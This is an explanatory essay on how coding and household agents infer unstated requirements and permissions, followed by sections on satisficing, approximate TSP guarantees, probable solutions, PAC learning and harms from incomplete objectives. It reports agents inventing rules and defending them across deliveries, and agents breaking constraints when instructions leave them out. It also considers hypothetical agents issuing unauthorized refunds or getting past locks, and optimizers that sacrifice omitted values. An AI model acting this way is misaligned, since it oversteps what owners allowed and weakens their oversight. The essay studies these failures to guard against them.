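In 72 of the attempts, the agent mishandled evidence available to it. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to train agents to use evidence better, which seems right. But in the most common failure, the agent also went beyond the words in the wrong direction. An agent that made up its own rule and defended it through several deliveries harmed the project more than one that stopped and reported what it had found. Agents invented rules more often than they deferred to a mistaken owner, but the prompt had warned them that the owner might be wrong, which probably discouraged deference.

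TiGanEval can't show how often agents infer too much. It includes only requirements that any reasonable owner of the project would need, so an agent never has to guess at a preference that reasonable owners might not share. The score counts only the five requirements, so an agent could redesign the shop's refund page without losing a mark, provided the five tests still passed. A real owner might be furious about the new page, but the simulated owner would never object because it is told only about failed requirements.

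### What happens in real sessions

Before building the tasks, Liu and colleagues studied 100 real coding sessions. They found that 56 percent of the opening instructions were incomplete, and judged that agents could have inferred 52 percent of the useful requirements that users added later. Doing so could have spared users much of the correcting. However, the annotators counted a requirement as inferable if any earlier part of the session pointed to it, including errors in the agent's own work, so fewer would have been inferable at the start. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, which makes a requirement easier to spot in the evidence.

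The sessions came from a collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The collection now holds almost 18,000 sessions, all from developers who chose to log their work publicly and so may not be typical. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 percent of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5 percent. The agents rarely stopped to ask anything.

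Users may have made some of those corrections because the agent did too much. They discarded 29.8 percent of the code agents wrote, but Baumann and colleagues don't separate unwanted additions from code that didn't work. The researchers read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that work unrelated to the request was one of the most common problems.

### Reading wishes from a room

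The idea that an agent can learn unstated requirements from its surroundings predates coding agents. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot can still infer that she cares about the vase, because she has been walking around the room and would probably have broken it already if she didn't.

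The robot considers different sets of values *θ* that Alice might have. For each, it works out how likely her past actions would have been to produce the present state of the room, *s₀*:

P(*s₀* | *θ*) = Σ P(*τ* | *θ*)

where the sum runs over every history *τ* that ends in *s₀*. It then chooses the values that make the present state most likely.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times, with a 10 percent chance of breaking the vase each time if she didn't care about it and no chance if she did. If she didn't care, the vase would have survived with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A robot that starts with even odds and sees the vase intact should now be 1/(1 + 0.12), or about 89 percent, sure that she cares. A trash robot could reason the same way about a laptop that has sat on the desk through years of trash days.

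In simulations, this method kept the robot from breaking the vase. It also led the robot to put a fresh battery in a toy train that Alice had kept running, although nobody had told it to. Two other methods, which discouraged the robot from changing its surroundings, protected the vase but couldn't get the robot to replace the battery, because they didn't distinguish helpful changes from other changes.

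The method failed when the vase stood far from anywhere Alice would have walked. The vase would have survived there whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did, and the odds stayed even. The robot gave the vase almost no value and broke it. Shah and colleagues also had to give the robot a list of relevant features and a full account of how its world worked. Later researchers have used richer evidence. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, a 2025 paper on household agents, an agent watches three earlier episodes of behaviour to learn preferences such as keeping perishable food in the fridge.

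In another simulation, the robot had no instructions. It saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples harvested, and began picking them, as the designers intended. But a real Alice might have picked only the two she wanted and been saving the rest for her neighbours. When the robot inferred from the unbroken vase that it should be careful, it was already on an errand Alice had set. Here it inferred a new task, which she had never agreed to.

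### Why an inferred need is not permission

Suppose the agent also finds in the shop's logs that some customers saw the error message and paid again by hand. It could infer, probably correctly, that the shop owes them money. It may even have a payment system key that lets it send refunds. But the owner asked only for a retry module, and might want to check each case, offer credit instead, or talk to an accountant before refunding anyone. Even an owner who would have approved every refund could reasonably object that the decision was theirs.

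Some evidence suggests that agents treat silence as permission. The agents Huang and colleagues studied broke constraints far more often when the instructions made them vague or left them out. Some of that is unavoidable, since an agent can't obey a rule it can't know about. The result is still a reason not to assume an action is allowed just because nobody has forbidden it.

AI developers have to settle this balance for their own products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask when appropriate. The assistant should follow the implied intent of instructions as well as their letter, and it may disregard an instruction it suspects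 is a mistake. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) likewise rejects "naive instruction-following" and asks Claude models to care about people's deeper interests and intentions.

OpenAI writes down many unstated standards as defaults and specifies who can change them. Context alone can override the weakest defaults, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed some swearing. Only an explicit instruction from someone with enough authority can override stronger ones. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment, as one would with an experienced professional, but prefers firm rules where mistakes would be severe or where people might manipulate the model. OpenAI's approach makes behaviour easier to predict, while Anthropic's should work better in situations nobody foresaw.

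OpenAI's rules on scope fit the distinction between evidence and permission well. Instructions from the company, developers and users have authority, but a tool's output has none unless someone with authority grants it. The agent can therefore use the shop's logs as evidence that a customer paid twice, but a line in them reading "refund all affected orders" does not authorize it to issue refunds. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

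Anthropic gives its highest priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, including their ability to tell a model to stop. Claude should respect this even when it is confident in its own reasoning. The rule is about oversight rather than everyday chores, but the reason for it also applies to the refunds. An agent may be confident and wrong, so someone has to be able to catch the mistake.

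Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, and Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's rules, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a system has to follow the spirit of its rules and people's implicit requests to work well. But he worries that a sufficiently capable system will reason from there to doing whatever it thinks is best overall. He compares this to Isaac Asimov's novels, in which robots built to protect individual people conclude that they should protect humanity as a whole, and begin to steer its history. The worry is speculative, but limiting the agent's permissions would help address it, because a clever argument about what people need wouldn't expand those permissions.

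### Contracts with gaps

People have long had to decide how far a worker may go beyond the words of an agreement. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions to AI systems with contracts. A *complete contract* would settle what each side must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because the parties can't foresee everything, listing what they do foresee takes too long, and a court may be unable to verify some of the facts. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

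Their main example is a worker paid for each box she carries across a room, who finds a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. She knows that the contract includes *implied terms*, which courts and custom supply when the written terms don't cover a situation. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

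Implied terms also have limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the worker can expect to have a duty to avoid breakages, but not a duty to finish the job if her employer locks her out. Presumably she also isn't entitled to climb in through a window, however much the employer wants the boxes moved. An agent that meets a password or a blocked connection is in a similar position. The obstacle may be a mistake, but it is stronger evidence that someone wanted to keep the agent out than the task is evidence that they wanted to let it in.

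Economists add that someone must have the authority to decide whatever a contract leaves open. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the ability to get one's choice carried out. The shop owner has formal authority over refunds, but only the agent has read the logs, so the owner can't exercise that authority well until the agent reports what it found. On this account, an agent that discovers an unstated need should often tell the owner about it before acting.

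The comparison has several limits:

- A fine or a bad reputation means nothing to a robot in itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that designers make the robot count an action as costly when it predicts that people would condemn it, which requires the robot to predict this well.
- Norms vary. People may not care about the vase if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, unless the vase is sacred to the patients. The researchers think that writing all such norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract.
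- A court fills gaps after the event, and can order someone to pay for a vase. It can't undo the deletion of an only copy, and an agent may take thousands of actions before anyone complains.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that no one has worked out the comparison in much detail for language models either. They may need it less in one respect, because their training data includes a great deal about what people condemn.

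### Separating requirements from permissions

Much of the dispute goes away if we separate unstated requirements from *unstated permissions*, which are actions that the agent may take although nobody mentioned them. Let *r₁, …, rₙ* be the requirements and *P* the set of permitted actions. A behaviour *b* is acceptable when

*rᵢ*(*b*) = 1 for every *i*, and every action in *b* belongs to *P*

An agent can infer requirements fairly freely and still stay within what the owner allowed, because adding a requirement can only shrink the set of acceptable behaviours. Adding a permission can only enlarge that set, so inferring one could take the agent outside what the owner allowed. If no permitted behaviour meets all the requirements, the agent should go back to the owner.

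In the original payment example, the agent infers that the shop must charge each order only once, and has the module check whether a payment went through before trying again. It needs no new permission, because the owner asked it to write the module. The tasks in TiGanEval need no new permission either, because every requirement is a test of the project the agent has been asked to work on. Each task also has a solution that passes all five tests. The benchmark's results therefore support looking for unstated requirements, but give no reason to relax limits on permission.

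Other actions in the same shop are harder to place:

| Action | Does the shop need it? | Did the owner permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check for an earlier charge before retrying | Yes | Yes, as part of the module |
| Edit a settings file so that the module runs | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Drop the retry and fix the slow connection instead | Perhaps | Unclear |
| Refund customers who paid twice | Probably | No |

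The settings file shows that an agent has to infer some permissions too. Nobody lists every file that a programmer may open, and even the literal prompt in TiGanEval allows small edits needed to make a requested change work. A rule against inferring any permission would stop almost all work. A sensible agent would instead require stronger evidence of permission for an action that is hard to reverse, affects other people or goes well outside the job. This is a matter of degree, and people will disagree about where to draw the line, as they did over whether the babysitter was allowed to use the credit card for a hotel.

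Dropping the retry is also difficult because the owner stated a method as well as a goal, and the agent believes the method is wrong. If the owner suggested a retry only because it was the first fix that came to mind, they will welcome a better one. But they may have a reason that doesn't appear in the project, such as a promise to a supplier. The agent could prepare the alternative, explain the evidence and let the owner choose before the change goes live. This takes little extra work when the owner can review the software, and it would also let the owner catch rules the agent had invented before they did damage.

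The separation helps least when the owner can't be reached and waiting does harm. Suppose that after the module goes live, a fault charges customers repeatedly while the owner is asleep. The agent could switch off the checkout, but that would also stop all sales, and nobody has given it permission to do that. Many owners would be angry if it did nothing, and some would be angry if it closed the shop on their busiest night over a fault affecting three orders. An owner who foresees this can grant permission in advance, for example by letting the agent pause payments, but not refund them, once it has confirmed a certain number of double charges. Otherwise, the agent has to guess what it may do as well as what the shop needs.

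## Optimal, satisficing, approximately optimal and probable solutions

An agent may know what its owner wants and which actions it is allowed to take without knowing how good the result has to be. Poole and Mackworth describe four common standards in *Designing Agents*. Let *X* be the set of plans the agent could follow, *c*(*x*) the cost of plan *x*, and OPT the lowest cost of any plan in *X*.

- An *optimal solution* is a plan with *c*(*x*) = OPT.
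- A *satisficing solution* is any plan that meets a fixed standard of adequacy, such as *c*(*x*) ≤ 120.
- An *approximately optimal solution* is a plan with *c*(*x*) ≤ (1 + *ε*)OPT, for a stated tolerance *ε*.
- A *probable solution* is a plan whose result is a solution with probability at least 1 − *δ*, for a stated chance of failure *δ*.

Take a hall with five pieces of trash in it and a robot that starts at the garbage can and has to return there. Its gripper is reliable except in the last row of the table:

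| Plan | Length | Trash collected | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route past all five | 100 m | 5 | Optimal |
| Slightly longer route past all five | 108 m | 5 | Approximately optimal (within 10 percent) |
| Short trip to the nearest three | 40 m | 3 | Satisficing, if the owner asked for three |
| Shortest route, with a gripper that sometimes drops things | 100 m | Probably at least 3 | Probable, if the owner asked for three |

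Poole and Mackworth note that these categories are "not exclusive". If the owner asked for at least three pieces, the 100 m and 108 m routes are satisficing too. The 100 m route is the shortest, so it also meets the standard of being within 10 percent of the best. The plan in the last row follows an optimal route and will probably collect enough, but might not.

The standards differ in what someone has to know to check them. One can check that a route collects three pieces of trash without comparing it to other routes. To confirm that the 108 m route is within 10 percent of the best, one must know that no route past all five pieces is shorter than about 98.2 m (108/1.1). However, a satisficing solution may not exist. If the hall contains only two pieces of trash, no plan will collect three, though some plan will still be the best available.

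A satisficing standard can also be as demanding as an optimal one. Poole and Mackworth give "all of the trash" as an example of a satisficing standard. If the owner wants all five pieces in no more than 100 m, only an optimal route meets the standard.

### Ordinal and cardinal measures

An *ordinal* measure only ranks results, while a *cardinal* measure also shows how much they differ. A ranking is enough to pick the shortest of several routes past the same five pieces, because we don't need to know how much shorter it is than the others.

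Ranking plans by a single measure isn't enough when the owner cares about both distance and trash. If only distance matters, the best plan is to stand still, and if only trash matters, it is to collect all five pieces however far the robot must go. The two rankings disagree on whether five pieces for 100 m is better than three pieces for 40 m, so the robot needs an exchange rate between trash and distance. The longer route collects two more pieces for another 60 m, so it is better only if the owner thinks a piece of trash is worth more than 30 m of travel.

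Uncertainty creates a similar need. One plan is certain to collect three pieces, and another is equally likely to collect five or one. Everyone may agree that five is better than three and three better than one, but that ranking fits both of these owners:

| | One piece | Three pieces | Five pieces | Certain plan | Risky plan (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who needs a clear doorway | 0 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
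| Owner who needs a spotless hall | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises average value needs these numbers, which economists call *utilities*. An agent that chooses the plan with the best worst case needs only the ranking. It would pick the certain plan for both owners, though that plan is wrong for the owner who needs a spotless hall.

A percentage also requires a meaningful zero. If the robot first had to travel 900 m from a storeroom, the two routes past all five pieces would become 1,000 m and 1,008 m. The second would still be 8 m longer, but the difference would fall from 8 percent to less than 1 percent. Somebody who asks for a result within 10 percent should therefore specify which quantity the percentage refers to.

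### Simon's case for good enough

Economists traditionally assumed that people know their options, have stable preferences and can work out which option is best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, replied that there was no evidence that people perform these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He conceded that the unconscious might be better at them than conscious thought, and that his alternative rested on casual observation rather than experiments.

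Herbert Simon replaced the full scale of values with two, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by an *aspiration level*. The person choosing identifies which outcomes would be satisfactory, then looks for an action that can lead only to those outcomes and takes the first one found. For example, someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer above $15,000.

One objection to calling both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon answered that the seller often can't choose between them, because offers arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In other cases, the extra money may matter so little to the seller that treating the two offers alike is a good approximation.

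The aspiration level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so a seller who gets no acceptable offers will eventually settle for less. People may instead look for new options. When Simon gave friends and students a problem in which one choice could lead to either a large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds, they tried to invent safer choices that weren't in the problem.

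Simon's reasons for satisficing come from limits on computation and knowledge. In chess, the next eight moves by each player can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Simon studied two positions from the middle of a game by looking for a move that led to a clearly won position and then checking the opponent's replies. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. This was a rough estimate from two positions, and the method works only when clearly won positions are common enough to find.

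People also often lack a common scale for the things they care about. A job has a salary, a climate and a degree of prestige, and few people could say how much of one they would trade for another. Simon's rule requires only a minimum for each. An owner can ask the robot to collect at least three pieces of trash while travelling no more than 60 m, without deciding how many metres a piece is worth. The 40 m trip qualifies, but so would a 60 m trip for the same three pieces, and the rule does not favour the shorter one.

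A defender of optimising can reply that satisficing is just optimising with the cost of search included. The appendix to Simon's article works through a version of this idea. The best price for the seller to insist on each day is the amount the house would fetch on average if it didn't sell that day. Say each day's highest offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must accept whatever comes on the third day. Waiting until then is worth $15,000 on average, so that is the price to insist on during the second day. On the first day, the price is

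(1/3) × 18,000 + (2/3) × 15,000 = $16,000

The seller can therefore choose an optimal aspiration level only if they know the probability of every future offer. Simon replied that people usually don't have that information. A real seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating probabilities. Simon accepted that one could speak of an optimal amount of persistence when someone does know the costs and probabilities.

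Simon used the word "satisfice" in a 1956 sequel to the 1955 article, which does not contain it. The sequel is about the environments in which organisms make choices, and Simon concluded there that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, considers the structure of the environment one of the most important factors in Simon's theory. The environment also matters to the trash robot. If half the objects in a room are trash, a robot that inspects objects at random and stops at the third piece of trash will inspect about six on average. If one in fifty is trash, it will inspect about 150, and a better search method becomes worthwhile. The name for the approach, "bounded rationality", first appeared in 1957, according to an introduction that Competition Policy International published with a reprint of the 1955 article.

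These arguments concern what an agent can know and compute, and leave open whether satisficing is safer when the objective is incomplete.

### Getting provably close to the best

The robot's job is a small case of the *travelling salesman problem* (TSP), which is to find the shortest route that visits every place once and returns to the start. The garbage can and five pieces of trash make six places, which gives only 60 possible routes, so a computer can compare them all. With 20 pieces of trash, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible routes.

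Nobody knows a fast algorithm that always finds the shortest route. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of places. Such an algorithm would prove that P = NP, meaning that whenever a computer can check a proposed solution fast, it can also find one fast. Most researchers believe that P does not equal NP.

An algorithm has an *approximation ratio* of *ρ* if, for every input, it returns a route of length at most *ρ* × OPT. The 108 m route has a ratio of 1.08 in this hall, but that doesn't guarantee that the same algorithm would do as well in another hall.

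A good guarantee is possible when distances obey the *triangle inequality*, which means that going directly from one place to another is never longer than going by way of a third. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010), a set of lecture notes, gives a method with a ratio of 2:

1. Find the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of connections that joins all the places. Removing one leg from the best route leaves a set of connections that joins every place, so the tree is no longer than OPT.
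2. Walk around the tree, using each connection twice. This takes at most 2 × OPT.
3. Skip any place already visited and go straight to the next. By the triangle inequality, skipping never makes the route longer.

Nicos Christofides and Anatoly Serdyukov independently improved this to 3/2 in the 1970s. Their method finds the places where an odd number of connections meet and joins these in pairs with the shortest total length, instead of using every connection twice. Every place then has an even number of connections, so the robot can use each connection once and end where it began. The added connections have a total length of at most half of OPT. Skipping all the other places on the best route gives a shortened route through only the odd places. Its alternate legs give two ways of pairing those places, and the shorter of the two is at most half the length of the shortened route.

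These arguments also help an agent judge its own work. If the minimum spanning tree for the hall is 80 m long, no route can be shorter, so the robot knows its 108 m route is within 35 percent of the best. The route is actually within 8 percent, but the robot can't work that out from the tree. Linear programming, a method for optimising under constraints that are simple sums, gives a stronger lower bound. If that bound were 99 m, the robot could show that its route was within 9.1 percent.

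### The current limits

The ratio of 3/2 was the best known for more than forty years, until Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan improved on it in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020). Their algorithm makes random choices, and its average route is at most 3/2 − *ε* times the best, with *ε* greater than 10⁻³⁶. The improvement matters because it proves that 3/2 is not the limit. They later removed the need for randomness. Gurvits, Klein and Leake raised *ε* to 2.18 × 10⁻³⁴ in 2024. *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026), a preprint without peer review, claims about 2.05 × 10⁻³⁰. On a best route of 100 km, even that value would lower the guaranteed maximum by far less than the width of an atomic nucleus.

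The algorithm may do much better than anyone has proved. In 2020 its inventors knew of no example where its average ratio exceeded 4/3. Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026) report in *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* that on some examples it does no better than 11/8. They prove a ratio of 10/7 for one class of inputs that includes such examples. A long-standing conjecture is that the best route is never more than 4/3 times the lower bound from linear programming. The smallest proven upper bound on that ratio is still 3/2 − 2.18 × 10⁻³⁴, according to *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant*.

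Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) show in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* that no fast algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than 111/110 unless P = NP, raising the previous bound of 117/116. They found a key part of the proof with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well.

| Distances | Best proven guarantee from a fast algorithm | Impossible for a fast algorithm unless P = NP |
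|---|---|---|
| Straight lines on a floor | Any fixed percentage above the best | Always finding the best |
| Triangle inequality, same both ways | Just under 3/2 | Better than 111/110 |
| Triangle inequality, may differ by direction | Below 15 | Better than 111/110 |
| No restriction | No constant ratio | Any constant ratio |

The figure for distances that differ by direction, as with one-way streets, comes from Vygen (2026), *Better approximation guarantee for Asymmetric TSP*.

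A standard of "within 10 percent" can therefore be easy, impossible or an open problem, depending on the distances. On an open floor, a fast algorithm can guarantee it. Under the triangle inequality alone, researchers have neither found a fast algorithm that guarantees it nor ruled one out. These results concern the worst arrangement of many places, so a robot with five pieces of trash can just check every route.

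Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for the general travelling salesman problem can guarantee a route within a factor *r* of OPT, whatever the value of *r*. *TSP with Predictions* (2026) credits this result to Sahni and Gonzalez in 1976. The proof uses the *Hamiltonian cycle* problem, which is to decide whether a network of *n* places has a route that visits each place once and returns to the start using only the network's own links. No fast algorithm can solve this problem unless P = NP. It becomes a travelling salesman problem if each link is given a length of 1 and each missing link a length of *rn*. If the network has such a route, OPT is *n*, and an algorithm with ratio *r* must return a route no longer than *rn*. If it doesn't, every route includes a missing link and is longer than *rn*. The length of the returned route would therefore show whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.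 *TSP with Predictions* also shows that predictions from machine learning don't remove this barrier, however small their error.

Which of these results applies depends on whether the robot may pass through a place more than once, a detail the owner would probably leave unsaid. If it may, we can replace the distance between each pair of places with the length of the shortest path between them. Those lengths obey the triangle inequality, so the ratio of 3/2 is available as long as distances are the same both ways. If the robot must visit each place exactly once, that ratio may not be available.

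The choice of what to measure can also make a guarantee possible. Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026), in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*, study lengths that satisfy a stricter version of the triangle inequality:

ℓ(*u*, *w*) ≤ *β*[ℓ(*u*, *v*) + ℓ(*v*, *w*)], with *β* between 1/2 and 1

This holds with *β* = 0.6 if the longest length is at most 1.2 times the shortest. Any route is then within 20 percent of the best, and their algorithm guarantees one within 10 percent. Lengths can be this similar when we measure them in time and the robot spends a while at each stop. If every stop takes at least five times as long as the longest trip between stops, the algorithm guarantees a total time within 10 percent of the best, but it doesn't guarantee this for the distance the robot travels.

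### Chance in the world and chance in the algorithm

Poole and Mackworth's example of a probable solution is a robot that must be 80 percent sure of having picked up three items, although it may drop some. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three items is as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least three items |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 |
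| 4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.93 |

The robot needs five attempts to meet the 80 percent standard. With five attempts, for example, the chance is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

A robot that notices when it drops something can keep trying until it has three pieces, which will take 4.3 attempts on average. It needs to settle for a probable solution only if it has to commit to a plan in advance or can't see what it is holding.

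The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the gripper is faulty on 30 percent of days and picks up nothing on those days, the chance of getting three items cannot exceed 70 percent, so no number of attempts would meet the standard.

A solution can also be only probable because the algorithm makes random choices, even when the problem itself involves no uncertainty. A whole number is either prime or not, but the Miller–Rabin test, one of the most practical ways to test a large one, relies on random choices. To test an odd number *n*, it writes *n* − 1 as 2ˢ*d* with *d* odd, and picks a random whole number *a* from 1 to *n* − 1. If *n* is prime, then either *a*ᵈ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, or one of the powers *a*ᵈ, *a*²ᵈ, *a*⁴ᵈ and so on, up to the exponent (*n* − 1)/2, leaves a remainder of *n* − 1. If neither happens, *n* is certainly not prime.

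For *n* = 15, *d* is 7. Choosing *a* = 2 gives 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 isn't prime. Choosing *a* = 14 gives a remainder of 14, so 15 passes the test. Only two of the 14 possible choices, 1 and 14, let it pass. For any odd number that isn't prime, at most a quarter of the choices let it pass. The chance that such a number passes with all of 20 independent random choices is at most 4⁻²⁰, or less than one in a trillion.

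This guarantee is stronger than the robot's. It holds for every input, provided that the choices are really random, and repeating the test reduces the chance of error. The robot's 84 percent depends on the 0.7 estimate being correct and the attempts being independent.

A result can be both probable and approximate. Azarmehr and Behnezhad (2026), in *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time*, describe an algorithm that estimates the length of the best route without reading most of the distances. With probability at least 2/3, its estimate is at least the true length and less than twice that length. The median of 15 runs would meet the same standard with probability at least 91 percent. The algorithm returns only a length, so it could help an owner decide whether the robot's battery will last, but it would not give the robot a route to follow.

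### When one mistake is worse than another

A *false positive* is a wrong positive answer, such as treating a laptop as trash, and a *false negative* is a wrong negative answer, such as leaving an empty box behind. Poole and Mackworth point out that in many applications one kind of error is much more acceptable than the other, so a single overall chance of error may not be enough.

Even a standard for one type of error can be ambiguous. The second edition of *Designing Agents* defines the false-positive error rate as the share of the computer's positive answers that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision. The robot that took its 12 best guesses got three wrong, so its rate is 25 percent. Many statisticians instead divide the number of wrong positive answers by the number of objects that aren't trash, which gives 3/90, or about 3 percent. If an owner demands a false-positive rate below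 5 percent, this robot meets the standard only under the second definition.

The two figures can be far apart in the primality test. Among odd numbers with about 300 digits, roughly one in 345 is prime. If the other 344 passed a single round as often as the bound allows, one time in four, 86 of them would pass for every prime, and nearly all the numbers that passed would be composite. In practice, composites pass far less often, and running more rounds solves the problem anyway.

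To decide about a particular object, the robot needs to know how costly each mistake is. Let discarding something the owner wants cost 20 and leaving a piece of trash behind cost 1, and let *p* be the probability that the object is trash. Taking it has an expected cost of 20(1 − *p*), and leaving it has an expected cost of *p*. The robot should take it only when

20(1 − *p*) < *p*, or *p* > 20/21 ≈ 0.952

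If a false positive costs *F* and a false negative costs *N*, the threshold is *F*/(*F* + *N*). If the two mistakes cost the same, the robot should take anything that is more likely than not to be trash. If losing a wanted object costs 200 and leaving a piece of trash costs 1, it should take only objects that are at least 99.5 percent likely to be trash. If those costs are 20 and 1, the robot should leave ten objects that are each 90 percent likely to be trash, because taking them has an expected cost of 20 and leaving them has an expected cost of 9.

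People rarely state this ratio when they set a task. "Take out the trash" is compatible with any threshold, so two robots that recognise objects equally well could behave very differently if their designers chose different thresholds. An owner may find it hard to put a number on how bad each mistake is, but could probably say how many pieces of trash they would pick up themselves to avoid losing one thing they wanted. If the answer is about 20, the threshold is about 20/21.

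### Probably approximately correct learning

The robot may also have to learn what counts as trash. *Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning combines the approximate and probable standards. It requires the learner to find, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a rule that misclassifies at most a fraction *ε* of future objects.

The simplest result covers a finite set *H* of possible rules, one of which is correct. The owner labels *m* objects, each an independent draw from the same distribution as the objects the robot will meet later. A *consistent* learner returns some rule from *H* that makes no mistakes on these examples. It meets the standard if

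*m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*))

where |*H*| is the number of rules.

We can see why by calling a rule bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction *ε* of objects. A bad rule gets any one example right with probability less than 1 − *ε*, so it gets all *m* right with probability less than (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−*εm*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets all *m* right is at most |*H*|e^(−*εm*). The formula gives the number of examples that makes this chance no more than *δ*.

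Imagine that the robot can recognise ten yes-or-no properties of an object, such as "empty", "torn" and "on the floor". Each rule is a list of properties, and an object is trash if it has all of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such lists. For an error of at most 0.1 and a failure chance of at most 0.05, the robot needs

*m* ≥ 10 × (ln 1,024 + ln 20) ≈ 10 × (6.93 + 3.00) ≈ 99.3

so 100 examples are enough. Doubling the number of rules would add only about seven examples, and reducing the failure chance to 0.005 would add 23. Halving the permitted error would double the number to 199.

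The PAC bound counts false positives and false negatives equally. Suppose two robots each misclassify one object in ten. If all of the first robot's mistakes discard something the owner wants, at a cost of 20 each, its average cost per object is 2. If all of the second robot's mistakes leave trash behind, at a cost of 1 each, its average is 0.1. Both robots meet the same PAC standard, even though the owner would care a great deal about the difference.

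For these rules, one learner makes only the less serious mistake. It starts with all ten properties on its list and crosses off any that a piece of trash in the examples lacks. It never crosses off a property that trash must have, so its list includes everything on the correct list and may include more. The robot may therefore leave some trash behind, but it won't take anything the owner wants to keep.

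That holds only if one of the 1,024 rules is correct. An owner might regard both empty bottles and old newspapers as trash, even though they share no property on the list. The learner would then cross off all ten properties and be left with an empty list, which would classify everything in the room as trash. A robot could discover the mistake by checking its rule against the objects the owner had kept, but not if it learned only from the contents of the garbage can.

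## Whether an incomplete objective should be optimised

All four standards measure a result against the written objective. A higher score means a better result if that objective covers everything the owner cares about, but it can mean a worse one if something is left out. A robot that earns points only for a tidy hall has no reason to be careful with the owner's belongings, and may score higher by being careless if that saves time. A robot that is better at finding high-scoring plans is also better at finding the ones that sacrifice whatever the objective omits.

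Some researchers would repair the objective and go on maximising it. Others would have the agent stop short of the maximum.

### What happens to an omitted attribute

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm. They describe the world by *L* attributes, each with a lowest possible value. A person's utility *U* rises whenever any attribute rises, but resources are limited, so once they are fully used, one attribute can rise only if another falls. The robot maximises a proxy objective that rises with each of *J* attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and does not depend on the rest.

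The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and improve its score.

That may be harmless if the lowest value is not very low. The second theorem covers cases where it is harmful. It requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a *compact* set, one that is bounded and includes its own edges. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will then eventually push utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails,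 at least one incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to cause this harm.

Suppose the owner cares about the tidiness of the hall, *a*, and the condition of their belongings, *b*, with 0 as the ordinary level of each. Careful handling takes time away from tidying, so *a* + *b* ≤ 4. The owner's utility is

*U* = −2^(−*a*) − 2^(−*b*)

so the loss from either attribute doubles with each unit it falls. The robot's objective mentions only *a*:

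| Tidiness *a* | Belongings *b* | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 8 | −4 | −16 |
| 14 | −10 | −1,024 |

The robot helps at first, and the owner is best off when both attributes are 2. After that, the robot's score keeps rising as steadily as before while the owner's utility collapses.

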